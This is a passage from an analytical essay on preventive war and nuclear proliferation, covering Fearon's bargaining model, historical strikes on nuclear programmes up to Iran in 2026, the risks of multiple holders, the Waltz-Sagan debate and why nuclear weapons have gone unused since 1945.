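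In Fearon's model, state A is rising and state B is declining, and they are dividing something worth 1 a year. Each year A demands a share, and B either accepts or goes to war. The winner of a war takes everything from then on. B values next year's share at only a fraction *δ* of this year's. A's chance of winning is *p*₁ if war comes this year and *p*₂ if it comes later, and a war costs B an amount *c*. A can try to buy B off by giving it everything this year, but B still does better to attack if

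*δp*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − *δ*)².

Suppose *δ* is 0.9, so a prize worth 1 a year is worth 10 in total. A's chance of winning a war is about to rise from 20 percent to 60 percent, and a war costs B 2. If B fights now, it has an 80 percent chance of winning 10, so war is worth 8 − 2 = 6 to B. Next year a war would be worth only 2 to B, so B would accept 20 percent of the prize every year from then on and A could take the rest. Even if A gives up everything this year, waiting is worth only 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 to B, so B attacks now.

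If A also loses 2 by fighting, it expects to gain nothing from the war. A permanent split of 70 percent for B and 30 percent for A would be worth 7 to B and 3 to A, which is more than either expects from war. A would gladly sign such a treaty this year, but B knows that next year A could demand 80 percent and get it.

War starts very easily in the model. With these numbers, a rise from 20 to 25 percent in A's chance of winning is enough. One reason is that Fearon assumes a war settles the matter for ever, whereas bombing a nuclear programme may only delay it. Before A's rise, A can demand no more than 40 percent, which leaves B with 60. Afterwards B gets 20, so each year of delay is worth 0.4 to B. If B loses 2 by carrying out a raid, the raid is worthwhile only if it delays A's rise by at least seven years. If B loses 0.5, a delay of two years is enough.

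Fearon stresses that in this model B, the declining state, may attack because it expects to have to keep giving way in peacetime, even if it does not expect to be attacked. His example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders worried that a stronger Russia would pursue a more aggressive policy in the Balkans. Russia could not credibly promise to hold back there, because once Russia was stronger, Austria would have had to accept whatever it did. Fearon doubts that this reasoning caused the First World War by itself, but he thinks it made German leaders much more willing to risk war.

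He also thinks preventive motives have historically mattered more than pre-emptive ones. He notes that even in July 1914, no leader argued that striking first gave such a large advantage that one side would attack whatever the diplomats agreed. But Powell (2006) shows that the same basic mechanism underlies preventive wars, pre-emptive attacks and disputes over things that will affect future bargaining power.

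In Fearon's model, the rising state can still avoid an attack by limiting its own strength. A country suspected of wanting a bomb could give up its enriched uranium and admit inspectors, but this helps only if the inspectors can see enough to satisfy the rival.

### When the programme is hidden

Fearon takes A's rise as given, but a country chooses whether to build a bomb. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro start from this point in *Known Unknowns* (2014). If B could see everything A was doing, B could threaten to attack as soon as work began, so A would have no reason to begin and there would be no bomb and no war. If A can hide the work, A may gamble on finishing before anyone notices, and B may attack on suspicion.

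Suppose that A finishing a bomb would do B 4 units of harm, and that attacking first, which is sure to work, would do B 1 unit. B should then attack whenever it puts the chance that A is building a bomb above 25 percent. If B's estimates are accurate, an attack made just above that level has nearly a three in four chance of hitting a country that was not building a bomb. The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 is the obvious example, since the occupiers found no active nuclear weapons programme.

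Poor information can also prevent an attack. A government that does not know where the important buildings are cannot be sure of destroying them, and one that thinks the bomb is still several years away will feel little urgency. The United States was in both positions in the late 1940s.

### The American monopoly, 1945–49

For four years the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, while a hostile rival, the Soviet Union, was clearly trying to build them. Bertrand Russell wanted the United States to use this time to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. He thought Stalin would probably give way, but by 1948 he was writing that if Stalin refused, a war would be worth fighting, even though it would be terrible. He later denied having held this view, then admitted in a 1959 BBC interview that he had.

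Von Neumann was blunter, according to *Life* magazine's 1957 obituary, which recalled him saying in 1950 that if others proposed bombing the Russians tomorrow, he would ask why not today. The Soviet Union had already tested its first bomb by then, so he was arguing for attacking before the Soviet arsenal grew, no longer for keeping a monopoly.

Washington did not take this advice. NSC-68, the strategy review that President Truman's officials completed in April 1950, considered preventive war and rejected it. It argued that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant, and that the attack would not work because the Soviet Union would probably not surrender and its army could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. In 1949, a military committee had estimated that the planned atomic offensive would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent without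 bringing about a surrender. The United States had only about 50 atomic bombs in mid-1948.

The moral objection may have been sincere, but the practical one would have been enough to rule out an attack. In terms of Fearon's model, war meant heavy losses and uncertain victory, even though the Soviet Union had no bomb. American intelligence also misjudged how soon it would get one. In 1949 analysts thought the first Soviet test would most likely come in mid-1953, but it took place in August 1949.

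President Eisenhower was still wondering in September 1953, in a memo to his secretary of state, whether duty to future generations might require the United States to start a war at the best available moment. His administration had officially rejected preventive war by early 1955.

*A Parable of Elites and Takeoffs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, retells the story as a missed chance. In its version, the genius von Neumann proposes an ultimatum that the Soviet Union accept inspection or be destroyed, but politicians are too sluggish to follow his plan. Readers replied that, for as long as the bomb remained dangerous, the United States would have had to inspect every possible rival and its own allies, and destroy any that openly refused. The essayist answered that inspectors need to watch only a few things, such as uranium ore and specialised equipment, and that surviving the Cold War does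 not show it was a safe alternative.

The second reply is sound, but the first understates how hard it would have been to enforce the ultimatum on Stalin. One reader observed that giving in would have invited further demands, so Stalin might have thought it better to call the bluff. This is Fearon's commitment problem again, but here the stronger side is the one that cannot credibly promise to stop making demands.

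### China's bomb, 1960–69

President Kennedy worried more about a Chinese bomb than many of his advisers did. *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, a survey by the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann of attacks made and considered, lists among his government's options using tactical nuclear weapons and sending Taiwanese saboteurs to the mainland to destroy key plants. In July 1963 Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, find out whether the Soviet Union would help to stop China or at least tolerate American action, but Khrushchev was not interested.

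In September 1964, President Johnson's senior advisers decided that they would rather let China test a bomb than make an unprovoked attack. Fuhrmann attributes the decision partly to the military losses they expected. State Department planners had also argued that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power very much. In Fearon's terms, the shift in power would be small compared with the harm from a war. An attack might not have worked, because American analysts expected China's first bomb to use plutonium, but the one it tested that October used uranium from a different plant.

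Five years later, the Soviet Union was considering an attack on China, which by then had atomic and hydrogen bombs. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought over an island in the Ussuri river in March 1969. That August, Boris Davydov, a Soviet diplomat in Washington, asked a State Department official over lunch how the United States would react if the Soviet Union bombed China's nuclear facilities. He got no encouragement. The Soviet premier met his Chinese counterpart at Beijing airport in September, and border talks opened in October.

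It is hard to tell how close this came to war. Fuhrmann thinks that Moscow seriously contemplated a strike, but a government planning a surprise attack had little reason to discuss it in Washington first. The question may have been partly a way to frighten Beijing into negotiating, and if so it worked. The case also can't show how much China's bombs mattered. China had few of them, and the Soviet Union could have destroyed many on the ground. A single surviving bomb might still have hit a Soviet city, but even without that risk Moscow would have faced a long land war against the most populous country in the world.

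### Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor near Baghdad that France had supplied to Iraq. Israel and Iraq were still formally at war but were not fighting at the time. Fuhrmann reports that ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian died. Iran had bombed the reactor the year before, early in its war with Iraq, but had done little damage. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, said that if Israel had stood by, Saddam Hussein would have built several bombs and Israel would have been lost. Begin feared that Iraq would use the bomb, which is a worse outcome than the bad peace in Fearon's model.

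Israel's raid destroyed the reactor, but it is much less certain that it delayed an Iraqi bomb. The reactor was under international safeguards, which would have made it hard to use for weapons. According to an article from Harvard's Belfer Center, the attack led Iraq to pursue a bomb with far more focus and determination, and the country was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability when the Gulf War interrupted the effort in 1991. If that is right, the raid turned a possible future option into an urgent project. Nobody can know what Saddam would have done with an intact reactor, but there is little sign that the raid made him give up.

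In 2007 Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb a reactor that Syria was secretly building at al Kibar with North Korean help. Bush declined. He wrote in his memoirs that the US Air Force could have destroyed it easily, but that an attack without warning or announced justification would cause "severe blowback". Israel bombed the reactor that September. Syria did not retaliate, and few leaders condemned the raid. Syria then bulldozed the ruins, apparently to keep inspectors from learning more.

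In both cases, the attacker could set the programme back by destroying one building. India faced a harder choice over Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta. Indira Gandhi approved a strike in the 1980s and then called it off at the last minute. Fuhrmann says officials in New Delhi feared international condemnation. They also faced a threat from Pakistan, which was considering strikes on Indian nuclear sites during the 1984 crisis.

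### A statistical study of attacks on nuclear programmes

Famous raids are a poor guide to how often states attack, because people forget the programmes that nobody bombed. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) say the Syrian raid led them to collect every known strike on a nuclear facility since 1941 and every known case in which a government seriously considered one. They counted consideration as serious if a leader or minister authorised force, asked another country to help, or argued privately for an attack. Their main statistical analysis covers 1941 to 2000.

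States were more likely to attack, or consider attacking, a country building the bomb if they had a past violent conflict with it, if its government was highly autocratic, or if its foreign policy interests diverged from their own. Neither the prospect of military retaliation nor fear of international condemnation seemed to deter them.

That last result is surprising, because accounts of why the United States didn't attack China and why India didn't attack Pakistan repeatedly mention the harmful consequences of attacking, including condemnation. The two kinds of evidence may describe different stages of a decision. A government that feels threatened enough will ask its generals for a plan regardless of the consequences, which may matter only when someone has to approve the attack. A study that counts near-attacks along with attacks could easily miss this difference.

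The small number of attacks is a larger problem. Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons, but most came during existing wars. The Allies attacked a heavy water plant in occupied Norway, Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi facilities in 1991. Those attacks are weak evidence about whether a nuclear programme can start a war. By 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps counted only two peacetime strikes, Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria. They reached two only by treating the American missile attack on an Iraqi enrichment plant in 1993, and the American and British bombing in 1998, as continuations of the Gulf War. With so few cases, no statistical method can separate the effect of dictatorship from that of long enmity, because Iraq and Syria were both dictatorships and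 long-standing enemies of Israel.

In the same 2012 article, Fuhrmann and Kreps predicted that an attack on Iran was less likely than the news coverage implied. One reason was that Iran had no history of open war with Israel or the United States. Another was that bombing probably would not work, because Iran had spread out its facilities and might have secret ones.

### Iran, 2025 and 2026

The first reason no longer applied by 2025. Israel and Iran had attacked each other directly in April and October 2024, so they now had the history of violence that Fuhrmann and Kreps thought was typically necessary for a strike on a nuclear program. On 12 June 2025 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, found that Iran was breaking its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day. On 22 June the United States bombed the nuclear sites at Fordow,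 Natanz and Isfahan.

President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the programme. Other American officials estimated a delay of around two years, while a leaked assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency put it at a few months. In the worked example above, a two-year delay justifies a raid with small losses but not one with large losses.

The second attack had far worse consequences. On 28 February 2026, two days after negotiations in Geneva, the United States and Israel began a much larger campaign that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in its opening strikes. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American allies around the Gulf and blocked the Strait of Hormuz, which caused a global fuel crisis. Thousands of people have died. A ceasefire collapsed in July, and fighting was continuing on 18 November, when JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information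 on nuclear material* (2026) reported that Bahrain and Kuwait were shooting down incoming drones.

American officials called the war pre-emptive. Trump said he believed that Iran was going to attack first. His secretary of state, Marco Rubio, argued that Iran would have hit American bases once Israel attacked. By that account, the United States was pre-empting retaliation for an ally's strike. Senator Mark Warner, whom Rubio had briefed beforehand, said there was no evidence that Iran was about to strike the United States. The nuclear argument for the war was preventive, because Iran had no bomb. Trump's stated aims also included destroying Iran's missiles and navy and, at times, replacing its government, so the war is weaker evidence about nuclear fears than the raid on Osirak.

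Fuhrmann and Kreps's doubts about effectiveness have held up better than their forecast. The bombing wrecked the known plants, and in October the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council he had seen no evidence that Iran had repaired them, according to Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026). But nobody outside Iran can say where its enriched uranium is. Before the first attack, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, a short technical step from the 90 percent that a bomb normally uses.

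In June 2026 the IAEA said it could not carry out its safeguards duties in Iran (Ynetnews, *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war*, 2026). In a confidential report that November, the agency wrote that it did not know the exact location of an underground enrichment plant at Isfahan, or whether the plant held any nuclear material (The National, *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant*, 2026). It also could not rule out that Iran had diverted uranium from peaceful uses.

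The attacks have made premise 4 truer. Inspections used to be Iran's main way to show what it was not doing. Iran has now told the IAEA that they cannot resume while the American military threat lasts. It has some reason for this position, because a record of where its uranium is would also show an attacker where to strike. The United States could promise not to use the record that way, but the promise would be hard to believe after two attacks. The missing uranium also gives Israel and the United States a reason to consider a third attack, the situation that worried Debs and Monteiro.

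### Before and after the first bomb

Israel and the United States bombed Iraq, Syria and Iran when none of them had a nuclear weapon. No state has yet carried out a preventive attack on a country that already had one. Waltz found such attacks hard to imagine. Fuhrmann objects that governments have considered them several times, and cites American talk of striking the Soviet Union in the 1950s and the 1969 crisis. He also notes that Iraq fired missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor in 1991, though Iraq was under heavy bombardment at the time and the missiles landed far from the reactor.

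Fuhrmann is right that a few bombs do not end a rival's temptation to attack. They do seem to have stopped rivals from attacking, but the evidence is thin, because attacks on countries without nuclear weapons have also been rare. Nine states built nuclear weapons after the United States did (the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea), and nobody bombed their programmes beforehand. In several cases a worried government had plans to, including Egypt against Israel in 1967 and the United States against North Korea in 1994. William Perry, the US Secretary of Defense in 1994, later said that Washington had been prepared to risk a war. Some of the nine had no enemy strong enough to try, or were allies of the only country that could.

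A wide gap in strength may make an attack more likely. *Replication Data for: Unfair fights*, which accompanies a study of emerging nuclear powers, reports that preventive conflict is more probable when the rising state starts out much weaker, and that a rival drawing level with the leader is not particularly dangerous. Israel's raids and the superpowers' restraint in 1949 fit this finding. China in 1964 and North Korea in 1994 fit less well, since both were far weaker than the United States and neither was attacked. But each could have responded to an attack by starting a large conventional war.

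These cases have limited relevance to the "pulled pin" argument. An attack on a country with no bomb is an attempt to keep premise 1 false by preventing a second holder. The attackers also used only conventional weapons, although Kennedy's officials considered nuclear ones. The cases therefore support the idea that governments distrust a rival's promises enough to start wars, but in none of them did a holder use the technology itself for that reason.

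The threat of attack gives governments that want a bomb a reason to build it quickly and in secret. No one has bombed North Korea's nuclear sites since it tested its first weapon in 2006, while Iran, which stopped short of building one, has been attacked twice.

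## Does each additional holder raise the danger?

The governments that bombed Iraq, Syria and Iran believed that one more nuclear state would make the world more dangerous. Premise 1 seems to support them, because each new holder is another government that can start a nuclear war by itself. But the only nuclear attacks happened when just one country had nuclear weapons, and nuclear retaliation became a threat only after a second country had them.

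### Two simple calculations

A group of *n* holders forms *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so two holders form one pair and today's nine nuclear-armed states form 36. If every pair were a rivalry, going from two holders to nine would raise the number of possible two-sided nuclear wars from one to 36.

Few of the pairs are rivalries, though. Britain and France are allies, and Israel has no quarrel with India. By a reasonable count, seven pairs are hostile: the United States with Russia, China and North Korea; Russia with Britain and France; and India with Pakistan and China. A tenth holder would form nine new pairs, but the number of hostile ones would depend on the country. Iran would add at least two, while Brazil might add none.

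The other calculation gives each holder its own chance of using the weapon. If that chance is 0.5 percent a year and the holders act independently, the chance that at least one of *n* holders uses it in a given year is 1 − 0.995^*n*.

| Holders | Pairs | Chance of use in one year | Chance of use in fifty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5% | 22% |
| 2 | 1 | 1.0% | 39% |
| 3 | 3 | 1.5% | 53% |
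| 9 | 36 | 4.4% | 90% |
| 100 | 4,950 | 39% | almost 100% |

The 0.5 percent figure is an illustration, and it is probably too high. Nuclear states have had the bomb for a combined total of roughly 500 years since 1949, and none of them used it in war during that time. If each state had a 0.5 percent chance of using it each year, the chance of no use over that period would be about 8 percent. At 0.1 percent a year, the chance would be 61 percent, and nine holders would carry a combined risk of 0.9 percent a year.

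The assumption of independence is a bigger problem, because a holder's readiness to use the weapon depends on who else has it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lone holder has a 2 percent chance each year of deliberately using the weapon on an enemy that cannot retaliate, and a 0.1 percent chance of using it by accident. A second holder that can retaliate might cut the chance of deliberate use to 0.2 percent for each of them. The total risk would fall from 2.1 percent to about 0.6 percent. Seven more holders with the same odds would raise it to about 2.7 percent. So an additional holder can lower or raise the total risk, depending on how many there already are, even if no holder's character changes.

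Some theorists expect the danger to keep falling as more countries get the weapon. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, his book-length debate with Waltz, the political scientist Scott Sagan quotes Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and William Riker, who held that the chance of a conflict between two countries turning nuclear drops to zero once all nations have the weapon. That could be true only if nobody ever launched by mistake. The threat of retaliation discourages deliberate attacks but doesn't prevent faulty warnings, and the risk of accidents does grow roughly as the table suggests. Dependence between countries can also raise the danger, since one country's use of the weapon, or even its alert, could set off another's.

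### The unilateralist's curse

When any one of several holders can act alone, the outcome depends on the judgement of the most willing one. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that this causes problems even among people who all want the common good. In one of their examples, twenty countries could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide that the risks are too great, but the twentieth disagrees and releases the particles.

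In their model, each of *N* agents estimates the value of an action and acts if the estimate is above zero. The estimates are right on average, but each contains a random error. If the action is harmful and each agent has a chance *p* of wrongly thinking it beneficial, the chance that somebody acts is again 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single agent then acts by mistake 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one agent does so is about 50 percent with four agents and 79 percent with nine.

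The arithmetic applies to any group in which one member can act alone, although leaders considering a nuclear strike don't usually ask what is best for humanity, and those watching the same crisis may make the same mistakes. The effect is smaller when the action is more obviously bad. If the true value is −3 instead of −1, each agent goes wrong only about once in 700 times, and the chance that at least one of nine does so is 1.2 percent. Attacking a rival with a secure second strike is obviously bad, so the curse adds little to the danger in ordinary times. It adds much more in a crisis that brings the fear of attack close to the *F*/*S* threshold, where striking and waiting look about equally bad and a small misjudgement determines which one a leader chooses.

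Bostrom and his co-authors suggest several remedies. The agents could pool their information, hold a vote, or each demand stronger evidence before acting. In one version of the model, a lone agent should act whenever its estimate of the action's value is above zero, but each of four agents should wait for an estimate above 1. The forum post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* therefore objects to treating the curse as a flaw of collective action that affects all agents. The objection is correct, but the remedies require trust. Nuclear rivals hide the relevant information from one another and would not accept a majority vote on whether to fight, so premise 4 rules out most of the remedies.

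The curse also applies when each party can block an agreement. If a treaty takes effect only when every party ratifies it, the most suspicious government can stop it for everyone. Two holders can disarm if both are willing, but nine can do so only if all of them are willing, or at least enough that the rest do not matter. Additional holders therefore make the danger harder to end, even if they add little to it in any one year.

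### Do new nuclear states become cautious?

The model treats each agent's judgement as fixed, but Waltz (1981) argues in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* that getting the bomb changes how a government behaves. A government with the bomb becomes a target for other nuclear states and has to worry about being blamed for things it did not do. Waltz expected weak states to be especially careful, because a few warheads could ruin them. He noted, for example, that more than a quarter of Egypt's people lived in four cities.

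Waltz pointed out that the United States, the Soviet Union and China avoided nuclear war even though they were most hostile when their arsenals were new, crude and presumably hard to control. He also cited rulers whom Westerners considered irrational. Idi Amin of Uganda stopped goading Britain once it seemed that British troops might come. Muammar Gaddafi's Libya and Egypt raided each other in July 1977, but neither let the fighting escalate. Waltz also questioned whether plotters would use nuclear weapons in a coup, asking whom they would aim them at.

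The examples of Amin and Gaddafi show that brutal rulers can care about their own survival. They show less about nuclear weapons, because neither man had any, and so neither had to rely on officers to decide whether a warning signal was real.

Stable deterrence requires that nobody launches a preventive war while a rival is arming, that both sides build forces able to survive an attack, and that nobody fires by accident or without authority. Waltz expects governments to meet these requirements because it is in their interest. Sagan objects that leaders may want to avoid destruction, but large organisations with their own routines and interests handle the weapons. He expects military organisations, left to themselves, to fail to meet some of the requirements.

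Sagan thinks officers are more open to preventive war than civilians are. Their training makes them receptive to fighting now instead of later, they prefer offensive plans that let them choose the moment, and they regard the postwar world as the politicians' job. He uses the United States as a hard test of his theory, reasoning that problems found in a professional force under firm civilian control are likely to be worse elsewhere.

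The American record on preventive war only partly supports Sagan's theory. Major General Orvil Anderson, who ran the US Air Force's war college, fits it. The air force suspended him in 1950 after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic sites in a week if ordered to. But Francis Matthews, the civilian Secretary of the Navy, had just called for a willingness to pay "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". Russell and von Neumann were also civilians, and Eisenhower, whose administration rejected preventive war, was a retired general. Sagan's case is stronger on protecting the weapons. It was Wohlstetter, a civilian analyst, who warned in the 1950s that American bombers were dangerously exposed, years after the air force had begun to rely on them.

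Among newer nuclear states, Sagan points to those run by the military or by civilian governments too weak to control it. Some of their armies focus more on domestic politics than on foreign threats, and some rulers promote officers for loyalty because they fear a coup. Narang and Sagan (2022), in *The Fragile Balance of Terror*, add that the Cold War had "effectively three" nuclear powers, because Britain and France were American allies and Israel and South Africa were on the margins. They worry most about dictators who answer to no one. Such rulers are more likely to want the bomb but less likely to build it successfully, because their bureaucracies are weak, although North Korea did succeed.

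Both sides of the debate use the 1999 Kargil war between India and Pakistan as evidence. Waltz had said that nuclear states never fight each other, and Sagan, in *Sagan Responds*, cites Kargil as proof that they do. Gerchicoff, in the *Journal of Defence Studies*, reads the same war as evidence that nuclear weapons made both countries cautious. Both readings fit what happened, because the two countries did fight but the war stayed limited.

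The longer record favours Waltz on deliberate use, but it is weak evidence about the states that worry Sagan. India, Pakistan and North Korea have had tested weapons for a combined 76 years or so, counting from 1998 for the first two and 2006 for the third. If each had a 1 percent chance of using one every year, there would still be a 47 percent chance that none had done so by now. Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate an unfair fight, because Sagan has to be right only once and Waltz every time. That is true if the question is whether anyone will ever use the weapon, but if it is whether the spread of nuclear weapons does more harm than good, the conventional wars that fear of the bomb prevented also count in Waltz's favour.

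Sagan proposed that the United States and Russia become more like the newer nuclear states, with small arsenals, warheads stored apart from their missiles and civilians in charge. Some of those states are now moving away from that model. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, estimate that India may have begun deploying a few warheads at sea on a submarine. They also think China may have placed up to 34 warheads with its operational forces.

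### Three rivals instead of two

China's build-up is turning a mostly two-sided contest into a three-sided one. Kristensen and Korda put Russia's stockpile at about 4,400 warheads in January 2026 and China's at about 620, up from 600 a year earlier. The American stockpile is about 3,700, based on the SIPRI range quoted in The News' *Nuclear disarmament era in reverse*. These figures exclude retired warheads. China already has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States, though its stockpile will probably remain much smaller than theirs.

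According to the US Defense Department, China has loaded more than 100 missiles into three new fields of silos. It is also developing an early-warning system. To Kristensen and Korda, the aim appears to be a stronger second strike. By Schelling's reasoning, that should reassure Washington, but the danger comes from how the United States and Russia respond.

Two rivals can both be satisfied with equal arsenals, but three cannot each match the other two combined. If A has as many warheads as B and C together, and B has as many as A and C together, then C must have none. If all three insist on that standard, at least one will always want more warheads. A less ambitious standard can also cause trouble. If American planners want 1,000 warheads to cover targets in Russia and 600 to cover targets in China, each country would face 1,600 warheads that could all be aimed at it. The United States cannot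 prove to either that it has reserved some of them for the other.

The race is avoidable if each side wants only to be sure it can retaliate, because a few hundred surviving warheads can deter two opponents as well as one. But American advocates of nuclear weapons are already pressing for steps in response to China's deployments, according to Defence Industry Europe's *SIPRI says nuclear armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals*. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, New START, also expired in February 2026.

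Use-or-lose pressure depends on the type of missile as well as the number. One missile carrying many warheads can threaten as many as ten silos, which adds to the pressure. China does not appear to have put multiple warheads on the missiles in its new silo fields. That would make each missile a less rewarding target, since an attacker must use at least one warhead to destroy a single warhead.

China, India and Pakistan form a similar triangle. India has been investing in longer-range weapons that seem meant for China, though its plans still depend heavily on its rivalry with Pakistan. Pakistan cannot assume that missiles built with China in mind would never be used against it. An American decision about Russia could therefore influence China's forces, then India's, then Pakistan's.

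Waltz thought that governments find it harder to judge threats in a world of several great powers than in a world of two, where each knows the other is the danger. With several, they misjudge who will side with whom, and he believed that such miscalculations cause wars. He was relaxed about new nuclear states partly because he did not expect any of them to compete militarily with the superpowers, an assumption that China's growth has weakened. He also saw a benefit in extra holders, because Moscow had to worry about British, French and Chinese retaliation as well as American.

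A third holder also makes it harder to tell who attacked. A missile launched from Siberia is obviously Russian, but the owner of a missile fired from a submarine, or of a bomb hidden in a ship, may be unclear. Waltz doubted that any government would gamble on staying anonymous. He imagined an unknown attacker striking a country that then blames a nuclear-armed Libya and takes the opportunity to destroy it. He thought this prospect would make Libya behave, but it also means that retaliation could hit an innocent country. Doubt about who attacked therefore weakens deterrence in the same way as doubt about whether the victim will retaliate.

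Finally, a third power might gain from a war between the other two. If the United States and Russia destroyed each other's forces, China would be the strongest country left, if it survived the consequences. Washington and Moscow both know this, which gives them another reason to keep the peace. It also gives an outsider a motive to provoke a war, and doing so has become easier. Nazir and Imtiaz's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* describes an example from the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, when AI-generated audio of a senior Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert was shared online. The fake did not cause a nuclear crisis, but it could add to the confusion even if neither government believed it.

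### When small groups hold the weapon

Nine holders are still few enough for each government to watch the others. Adding more would not by itself make mutual deterrence fail, although *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, a forum post about weapons that advanced AI might make cheap, claims that it "breaks down as the number of actors increases". In Powell's model of a crisis among several powers, a threshold of 0.95 guarantees stability for up to nineteen of them, and a first strike is not inevitable even with more.

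The claim needs further assumptions, most of which the post states. The weapon must be cheap and enormously destructive, and defending against it must be impossible or far more expensive than attacking. The post gives the example of an attacker who overwhelms a country's preparations by releasing two pandemics at once. Some holders must also fail to meet Van Evera's conditions for deterrence, such as a terrorist cell with no territory or a person who wants to die along with everyone else.

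If such people are rare, the danger they pose depends on the number of holders. Suppose one person in a million would use the weapon in a given year. The chance that at least one holder uses it that year is about 1 in 100,000 with nine holders and 63 percent with a million.

A commenter on the post replies that a handful of people could harm the strongest states but never defeat them. The commenter thinks this is good because cheap weapons protect ordinary people from oppression, and gives the example of peasants, whom the powerful had to take seriously once they had guns and could shoot a knight. The first point is a fair reply to anyone who expects a terrorist cell to conquer a country, but it doesn't rebut the weak conclusion, because a group can kill millions of people without defeating an army. The second point applies to people who want something and can bargain for it, but not to those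 who simply want destruction.

Nuclear weapons do not fit the claim well. So far, only states have made the uranium or plutonium for a bomb, so a small group would probably have to steal a weapon or its material. Sagan accuses Waltz of ignoring nuclear terrorism, and each new nuclear state adds places to steal from. Other weapons are easier to make and use, but still difficult. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained chemists, and its 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people, far fewer than the gas could have killed.

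A group that wants to cause a global disaster has to find a workable method, obtain the materials, make the weapon, avoid the police and deliver it on a huge scale. If it has a one in ten chance of succeeding at each of those five steps, it succeeds once in 100,000 attempts. If better technology raised each chance to one in two, it would succeed about once in 32 attempts.

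## Why have rival nuclear states not used the weapon since 1945?

The only country to use nuclear weapons in war, the United States, did so when no other country had them. This is the best evidence against the strong conclusion, because the early 1950s came close to meeting its conditions. In 1950 the United States had about 300 bombs and the Soviet Union had a handful, so Washington had a large first-strike advantage and expected it to shrink. That winter, American troops were retreating in Korea from the army of China, a Soviet ally. If the strong conclusion were true of nuclear weapons, we would expect some country to have used one around then.

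The reason rival nuclear states have not used the weapon since 1945 matters for the weak conclusion. If fear of retaliation has deterred them, it may continue to do so for as long as the arsenals exist, but if they have only been lucky, their luck could end at any time.

### Five explanations

| Explanation | What it predicts | Awkward fact |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Holders do not attack anyone who can retaliate | They have also spared countries that could not |
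| Taboo | Leaders reject use even when it would be safe and useful | American leaders seriously considered use in the 1950s |
| Low military usefulness | Holders refrain when ordinary weapons do the job as well | Armies bought thousands of nuclear weapons for the battlefield |
| Peace for other reasons | States without the bomb are at peace too | Nuclear rivals have had many crises and some fighting |
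| Luck | Near misses, then use sooner or later | The longer the run, the less likely it is to be luck alone |

Deterrence explains the behaviour of rivals well, but it can't fully explain why nuclear states have also held back against opponents that had no nuclear weapons. Argentina had neither a bomb nor a nuclear ally when it seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982. Its generals evidently did not expect a nuclear attack in response, and Britain sent a fleet instead. The United States lost in Vietnam and the Soviet Union lost in Afghanistan without using a nuclear weapon in either war. In *The Nuclear Taboo*, the political scientist Tannenwald (1999) calls deterrence a "wrong or incomplete" explanation of non-use. She grants that luck played a part, but argues that many people came to see any use of the weapon as unacceptable.

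This attitude took time to develop. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *What Is the Nuclear Taboo and Is Putin About to Break It?* describes how Eisenhower gave commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons in an emergency if they could not reach the president. In March 1953, he and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that the taboo would somehow have to be destroyed. They would hardly have said this unless the taboo already constrained them, but they plainly did not share it.

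Some sceptics accept that the convention exists but doubt that morality has much to do with it. Tannenwald describes this rival account, in which states follow a rule against use because the weapons are uniquely destructive and nobody can defend against them. A country that breaks the rule might win one war, then find that others use the weapon more freely, perhaps against it. Both this account and the moral one predict non-use in ordinary times. Their predictions differ when a government is desperate and no longer cares about precedent, which has rarely happened.

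Using nuclear weapons would also often have achieved little. In 1967 four physicists advising the Pentagon estimated that it would take about 3,000 small nuclear weapons a year to replace the bombing of North Vietnam's supply lines. They also warned that large American bases would be excellent targets if the other side obtained such weapons. Their study therefore supports both explanations, that the weapons were of little use and that the risk of retaliation deterred their use. The explanations overlap even more in the Korean War, when American planners wanted to save their bombs for a war in Europe, good targets were scarce, the allies objected, and the Soviet Union might have responded elsewhere.

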